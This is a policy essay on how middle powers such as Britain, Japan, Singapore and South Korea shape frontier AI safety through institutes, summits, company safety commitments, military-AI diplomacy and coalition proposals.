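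Britain has done much less through law than through its institute. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. As of 30 July 2026, all of Britain's binding provisions on AI were in two laws about other subjects, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none put a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The institute has no statutory powers, and companies choose which models to submit.

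The institute's size and persistence are good evidence that at least some of the British government believes in the danger. A wish for credit from the Bletchley summit would hardly explain about 200 staff three years later, under a different party. But the institute also gives Britain standing. In October 2026 Microsoft's Brad Smith named Britain as the country to lead on international AI safety standards, and *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까* (김, 2026), in ZDNet Korea, reported calls for South Korea to improve its own testing.

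The absence of a law is consistent with the access motive. The British government sees new models only with the companies' consent, so it has a reason not to offend them, and it also wants their investment. The record suggests that Britain will spend public money on safety but has not been willing to risk its relations with the companies.

### Japan

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use and sets no fines. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant Japanese provisions, all in guidance or strategy documents.

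Japan's rules may be stronger than their legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, for example, calls for testing before a system is used and again after a major model update. Suppliers who ignore it risk losing government business. But the guideline doesn't affect companies that never sell to the government, and many of its checks concern ordinary reliability and security rather than catastrophe.

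Japan's plan to expand its safety institute is more informative. Growing from 31 people to 60 within a year, and eventually to about 200, would be a real commitment if it happened. Japan has not hosted a summit and is not among the announced hosts for 2027 and 2028, so wanting to look good as host cannot explain the plan. Japan might be concerned about its standing in the G7, since it is closely associated with the Hiroshima Process, or it might be emulating Britain, whose institute is now about the size Japan plans to reach.

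Some of the institute's work attracts very little attention. On 8 and 9 October 2026, it held its first joint technical workshop with the South Korean institute, for 30 researchers and engineers (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). Such a meeting does little for either country's image, so the two institutes more likely wanted to learn from each other. But the workshop cost too little to show how worried either government is.

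### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. Using people who already knew the subject was sensible, but it was also cheaper than creating a new body, so it is weaker evidence that the government believes in catastrophic risk. The institute has since done practical work, testing AI agents with South Korea.

Singapore's best-known contribution is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, from May 2025. It came out of a conference of about a hundred researchers and officials, including some from the United States and China. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after their release. The document imposes no obligations on anyone, including Singapore's own companies, but it gave American and Chinese researchers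 a shared list of problems when their governments agreed on little.

Singapore's rules are detailed but mostly voluntary. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions in 13 documents. Three are binding law, but none of the three requires developers to test a model. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework addresses AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few documents outside the EU do. In 2023 the government also committed to testing frontier models itself. This level of detail suggests that officials expected people to pay attention to the subject, though they may have borrowed some of it from elsewhere.

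The record mainly supports the view that Singapore is practising niche diplomacy to gain access and standing. Singapore is small, trades with both great powers and benefits from being a place where they can meet. It also put its name on the resulting list of technical research problems, which is consistent with seeking status. But such a list is an odd choice for a government that wanted only publicity, so concern for the public good probably played some part. The record does not rule out sincere belief in catastrophic risk, because Singapore has not faced a choice that would require it to give up much.

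### Does weak law show a lack of belief?

One reply to these criticisms is that a country may fear catastrophic risk but pass no strict law because it cannot control how developers train their models. Schwab and colleagues describe their twenty jurisdictions as governing models built elsewhere, by companies that the jurisdictions "cannot license or tax". Anton Leicht, whose argument they discuss, thinks such countries can do more useful work on how AI is deployed than on how it is developed.

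The reply is partly right. A small country that demanded changes to a frontier model might lose access to it. Even requiring paperwork may achieve little, because a company can write extra documents for a strict market and sell the same model everywhere. Some experts expect the EU's rules to have more effect, since the safety measures in its code apply to the model itself and would be expensive to vary by country. But the EU is a much larger market than South Korea or Singapore.

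Countries without frontier developers still have some legal authority. The EU regulates foreign companies that offer models in its market, and South Korea requires large ones to appoint a local representative, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. These countries often lack the bargaining power to enforce strict rules without risk, but they can still write them. Kenya and Nigeria have less bargaining power than South Korea or Britain, yet both have drafted stricter duties than Britain has.

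A lack of jurisdiction also cannot explain weakness in areas that a government fully controls. South Korea can hire more evaluators without OpenAI's permission. Any government can require its own banks, hospitals and power companies to report serious AI failures, but half of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. South Korea's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which set no deadline or penalty. In mid-2026 its government was consulting on a further notice for the largest systems, and that notice might fill part of the gap.

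Of these states, Britain has the weakest case for saying it lacks jurisdiction, because its law can reach Google DeepMind's offices and staff in London. A strict law might persuade the parent company to move some of the work elsewhere, which would cost Britain investment. Britain would also risk losing the access to new models that companies give it voluntarily.

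## What influence has convening given middle powers over frontier AI?

Convening has helped middle powers persuade AI companies to publish safety plans, but there is little evidence that it has changed how those companies train their models. It also did not protect the hosts' access to the best models when the American government temporarily cut off all foreigners in June 2026. The clearest evidence comes from the promises companies made in Seoul and from a separate series of summits on military AI.

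### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

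Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Under the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company would assess its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

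The promise to stop is stronger than anything governments accepted at the summits, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Companies also agreed to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their "home governments", the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. The text the hosts negotiated therefore gave South Korea an advisory role with Naver and Samsung but not with OpenAI, and the leading developers were to take advice from the US government.

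### Who kept the promise

Many companies missed the deadline or met it only partly. Shortly after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. The grades are the group's own judgement, and its count of ten is strict, because a published framework with one part missing counted as a failure.

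The British government added more companies to its official list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, and the total reached twenty. In late 2025 their record was as follows, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the testing group METR:

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe AI risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
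| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that had not published the frameworks they committed to, which is correct if IBM's and Samsung's documents don't qualify. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Neither had Mistral, France's leading AI company, although France hosted the summit that served as the deadline. France either did not press Mistral very hard or pressed and failed.

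Several of the published frameworks also omit things the companies had promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had none of the three and dealt mainly with problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Naver's framework covered loss of control and biochemical weapons, but METR did not find capability thresholds in it.

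Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The scores were low, which they accept may be natural for a young field measured against industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their more serious complaint is that the wording is too vague for readers to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews.

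By 2026 the largest developers had a stronger reason to follow their safety frameworks than a promise made in Seoul. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a developer that ignored its framework could be breaking state law. No summit host could have threatened OpenAI with legal consequences for doing so. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to define measurable levels of risk.

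### How much credit do the hosts deserve?

The companies with the most advanced models had adopted frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that the Seoul commitments drew on existing frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain and South Korea can therefore take credit for at most nine of the twelve frameworks, and those nine mostly cover less capable models.

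The timing suggests that the summits deserve some credit for companies' safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies have announced at least twelve, more than half of them in 2025, the year of the Paris deadline. Some of these companies were also preparing for the EU's code, so the deadline was probably not their only reason.

In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, METR and Anthropic were the norm entrepreneurs, and the two governments helped the norm to cascade by supplying a date and a public list of names. Without the list, nobody could have counted the defaulters, and Mistral's silence would have looked like an ordinary business decision. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them, and publicity is a modest form of influence that works only on companies that care about their reputation with the people who track compliance.

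Developers can fall behind on their promises when compliance is hard to check. At the earlier Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the British institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

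### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Governments endorsed a non-binding document at each. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singaporean school of international studies, gives these figures:

| Summit | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
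| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 40 | No | No |

Eighty-five governments attended the Spanish summit, and fewer than half endorsed the result. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* gives an earlier count of 35 endorsements, and a few more governments evidently signed later.

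Horowitz and Kahn think governments that are unsure of their future relations with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The figures are consistent with this. Support did not fall when China withheld its endorsement in 2024, but it fell by about a third when the United States did so too. RSIS offers another explanation, that the summit lost momentum because it took place months later than planned. It also mentions the quarrel between Washington and European governments over Greenland. Three summits are too few to establish which explanation is right.

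Neither the United States nor China endorsed the final Spanish text, although it left out three of the five main recommendations from an expert commission set up through the summits. The three were a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS was not surprised by the nuclear omission, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The United States did endorse India's New Delhi declaration, which had dropped the word "risk". Diluting a text may therefore help a host win a great power's support, but it doesn't guarantee it.

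The military AI summits led to a UN process that may outlast them. The Netherlands and South Korea, which were behind the summits, also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the later one called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. RSIS argues that the two countries used the UN to bring the summits' ideas to more states, so it rejects some observers' claim that the UN process drew governments away from the summits. The two countries have become agenda-setters on military AI, although armed forces are adopting the technology much faster than diplomats are agreeing on rules for it.

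Horowitz and Kahn advise middle powers to continue whether or not the great powers take part. They could still share good practice and help poorer countries develop policies. This advice is sensible for military AI, because middle powers can change how their own armed forces use it. It applies poorly to frontier AI, where the United States and China control nearly everything the participants would want to change. RSIS doesn't know whether there will be a fourth summit.

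### Leicht's critique

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht argues that AI safety advocates have asked middle powers to do the wrong job. According to Leicht, these advocates share an untenable belief that middle powers can be used to influence American AI development. Safety groups have promoted EU and British regulation, lobbied governments to put pressure on Washington, and sought signatures for treaties.

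Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, which is unpopular and which the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing. He concedes that the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice is an effective tool, but expects it to fail once developers find its rules too burdensome, because they can ask the American government for help. He also doubts that the code adds enough to California's law to justify the effort that went into it.

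Europe once used this method successfully with its data-protection law. Leicht explains that the law changed the behaviour of foreign companies partly because few politicians were watching while officials worked out the details, and companies had built their systems around it before opposition grew. The method works less well after the first time. Governments now regard AI as central to their power and wealth, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation either.

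Leicht also argues that the strategy does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and governments at home may distrust advisers who want them to use their limited influence on a global cause. This part is plausible, but he supports it with little beyond his own knowledge of the debate. He gives no evidence that American safety bills failed because of what European campaigners did.

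Leicht argues that middle powers should work on what happens after a model's release. They may be the first to suffer from criminal or terrorist misuse, and since they can't control the models, they have good reason to pay for defences. They are also more exposed to economic loss than the United States. If AI replaces American workers, the government can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money. A country whose workers lose their income to foreign AI companies has no comparable source of revenue. Better national strategies could also reduce the risk of war, because a government that expects AI to weaken it permanently may be tempted to act while it still can.

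The Seoul commitments fit Leicht's critique fairly well. They had the least effect on the most important developers, and an American state, not a summit host, turned the promise into law for the largest of them. But the critique is weaker against convening than against regulation. A summit doesn't force companies to do anything, so it gives Washington less reason to retaliate. The Seoul commitments also helped spread a practice that lawmakers later used, though lawmakers might have copied it directly from Anthropic.

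Leicht's recommendations have become more ambitious. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a later interview, summarised by Tom Reed, Leicht proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about 500 billion dollars over four years. That is 125 billion dollars a year, nearly nineteen times South Korea's entire AI budget for 2026. If these countries succeeded, they would no longer be AI middle powers in the sense used here.

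The adaptation strategy has critics too. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, calls it dangerous to suggest that Europe can thrive by building American models into its factories. Caffarra accuses the strategy's supporters of being willing to concede almost anything for access, including cheap energy and easier permits for the big American cloud companies. Europe would become more dependent on the companies it hoped to bargain with.

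### Markets, tests and chokepoints

Miailhe makes the opposite case to Leicht's in *Korea's role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI*. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would welcome slower development but could not arrange it alone. Miailhe thinks middle powers could help because others do not suspect them of seeking dominance. He proposes that South Korea use APEC to form groups of economies that agree on safety tests for advanced models, reporting of serious incidents, and basic safeguards before deployment. He argues that companies would comply because South Korea, the EU, Britain, India and Brazil together have billions of users.

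The failed 2023 call for a six-month pause asked companies to stop without assuring any of them that rivals would stop too. Miailhe's answer to this problem is a good one, since shared tests would apply to every company at once. But he assumes that these governments would keep a popular model out of their markets, and Leicht argues that they would give in to American pressure. Miailhe also co-founded AI Safety Connect, which convenes governments and AI companies, so he can be expected to favour convening.

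The events of June 2026 show how hard it would be for a middle power to threaten to refuse a frontier model. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing a new model, and later lifted both restrictions. A country that fears losing access to a model can't easily threaten to refuse it. The order covered all foreigners, so countries that had hosted summits were not exempt.

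Winter-Levy and his co-authors think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or freely available alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, with one company or a small group developing systems that others can't copy. The United States has the means and a motive to restrict access to them. A middle power's best chance may then be to control something the frontier developers need, so that Washington hesitates to cut it off. According to the Carnegie paper, such chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. South Korea has one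 in memory chips. Hosting a summit doesn't create a chokepoint, and a country that has one would be worth listening to even if it had never hosted a summit.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht's plan for allied frontier models, suggests that middle powers pool their chokepoints first and use them to bargain for access. This would be much cheaper than 500 billion dollars. It would also require the kind of coordination that convening is supposed to produce, since one country's threat to withhold a component is weak if another can supply it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about capability: no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but together they can keep some freedom of choice.

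Testing and verification depend less on threats. *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that the South Korean safety institute's agreement with OpenAI covers a global framework for evaluating AI security and tests suited to the Korean language and society. OpenAI can use this work, so it has a reason to cooperate. But a test that finds something alarming may not lead to action. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings.

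A neutral country could also check whether the great powers were keeping an agreement with each other. No such agreement exists, but people in the industry increasingly want one. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow development if the risks grew beyond what humans could oversee. Inspectors take years to train, so it would make sense for middle powers to start training them before anyone asks.

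Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about 10 million dollars for research on roles for middle powers, including supply-chain leverage, independent evaluation and verification. It credits middle powers with three achievements: the EU's binding rules, Britain's invention of the AI safety institute, and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. Only the Singapore Consensus came mainly from convening. Leicht and Lucía Velasco, who co-wrote the plan for reforming the summit series, both advise the foundation, so the two camps are closer than their arguments suggest. Both camps want middle powers to have bargaining power, but they disagree about whether those countries should use it to slow frontier development or to advance their own security and prosperity.

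### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

In the most ambitious proposal, the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI call for middle powers to sign a binding agreement that would prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from developing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The agreement would not need either superpower to cooperate at the start.

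They start from the danger to countries that are not in the race. If a superpower loses control of such a system, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it may permanently dominate everyone else. A middle power can ally with one side and hope to be treated well, but it has no influence over whether the technology is safe. The precedent of nuclear deterrence offers little reassurance, because two nuclear powers can hold each other in check, whereas the first country to automate AI research might pull further ahead until nobody could resist it.

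Members would first control exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would also accept a verification system so that inspectors could confirm that no member was doing forbidden research.

The penalties for outsiders would grow with the danger of their research. Members would tighten export controls first, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally isolate the offender economically. In the most extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would set the penalty for each act in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect. All members would respond together so that an outsider could not direct its retaliation at one of them.

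None of this would begin until the members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, a country could sign without provoking Washington or Beijing or bearing the cost of sanctions too weak to work. As more countries joined, staying out would cost more. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow. The plan's designers warn that trade pressure may work only if the coalition forms early, since a superpower that believed it was close to total victory might accept almost any economic loss.

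The population threshold is harder to meet than the output threshold. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce well over 20 per cent of the world's output but have less than 10 per cent of its people. To meet the population threshold, they would need India, which has about 18 per cent, or several other very populous countries. India's government has shown no interest in confronting Washington over superintelligence.

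Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to control frontier development from outside, but thinks it could not happen because every member would have strong reasons to defect and none could withdraw gracefully once the penalties began. He also objects to the self-defence clause, which he reads as a threat of sabotage against a country that many members rely on for protection.

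### Would states that joined for standing pay the price?

A government that wants standing would probably sign early and leave before the agreement took effect. Signing requires almost nothing of a government while the coalition is below its thresholds, and it would earn praise from people who worry about AI. This makes the agreement easy to join, but it also makes early signatures weak evidence of commitment. The membership might look impressive until it approached 20 per cent, when each signatory would have to decide whether to stay and be bound by the agreement.

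The toy model of motives illustrates the gap. In that model a catastrophe would do 300 units of harm to a country, and standing was worth 4 units at its height. Suppose joining the active coalition would do 12 units of harm through lost trade and American retaliation. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would lose 8 units overall, so it stays out. A believer joins only if it thinks its membership lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about 2.7 percentage points. If membership also offends the states whose opinion the government values, so that standing falls to minus 2, the required reduction rises to about 4.7 points.

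Few governments could think their own membership mattered so much, except the one that took the coalition over its threshold and the few that control essential parts of the supply chain. But these suppliers also have the most to lose. If it joined, South Korea would have to stop selling AI memory chips to American customers and restrict the American AI services that its companies use. Its government has already said that becoming a leading AI power matters more than slowing down, and the G7 countries it seems most eager to impress include the United States.

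The military summits are a rough test of this reasoning. Support for the Spanish document fell without American backing, although the document demanded almost nothing of governments that endorsed it. Governments that hesitate to sign a mild text without the United States are unlikely to join an embargo against it. A frightening AI accident could change that by convincing governments that the danger is real. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House study's prediction that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a crisis that crosses borders.

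### Carney's speech and Britain's chances

Mark Carney gave these proposals a political slogan in his speech at Davos on 20 January 2026. Drawing on *The Power of the Powerless*, an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel, he said that the idea of a rules-based order backed by American power had become a fiction. He proposed "coalitions of the willing", a phrase Miailhe quotes, in which like-minded countries act together where older institutions can't.

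The first big test came on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting NATO allies. The middle powers took no joint position. Germany, France and Britain together condemned Iran's counter-strikes, while Canada issued a vaguer statement of its own. Oxford Political Review concludes that middle powers agree more easily on specific economic interests than on principles. Canada's AI strategy names the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Japan among its partners. These are sensible choices for attracting investment, but the group is unlikely to confront Washington over AI safety.

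In November, after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, the columnist Gideon Rachman argued in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Newman's *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) raises a different concern, that private companies rather than states are writing the rules for AI. The Seoul commitments support Newman's view, since the companies had written the first frameworks themselves. But an order from Washington was enough to override what Anthropic had promised to fifteen countries, so the June cut-off supports Rachman's view.

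Britain is probably the best-placed convener. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Britain has the largest testing institute of any middle power, helps to lead a 34-state coalition supporting Ukraine, and will chair the G20 in 2027. Its foreign secretary wants it to be a "convening superpower", according to Oxford Political Review.

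But when the heads of the leading American AI companies decided in September 2026 that they wanted rules and a slower pace, they asked their own government (McKinney and Haggard, *Why AI needs more time*, 2026). By the end of the month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports that the United States would continue to let the companies regulate themselves (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The plan is voluntary, as the Seoul commitments were, but the White House can threaten the companies with legislation and export controls, while South Korea and Britain had no comparable threat.

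Companies still accept British invitations. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten principles for "responsible development", known as the Dumfries House Principles after the Scottish house where King Charles had hosted an earlier meeting. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them over about two months. The principles are further evidence that Britain can bring the companies together and get their signatures. Whether the companies will behave differently is unknown, as it was in Seoul in May 2024.

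Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" for countries that choose to align with a superpower. They should get written guarantees of access that specify when the supplier may suspend it, and keep enough expertise at home to evaluate foreign systems. Britain already has the expertise. Written guarantees would be harder to obtain, because the companies can't promise to defy their own government, and Washington has little reason to give up a power it used in June.
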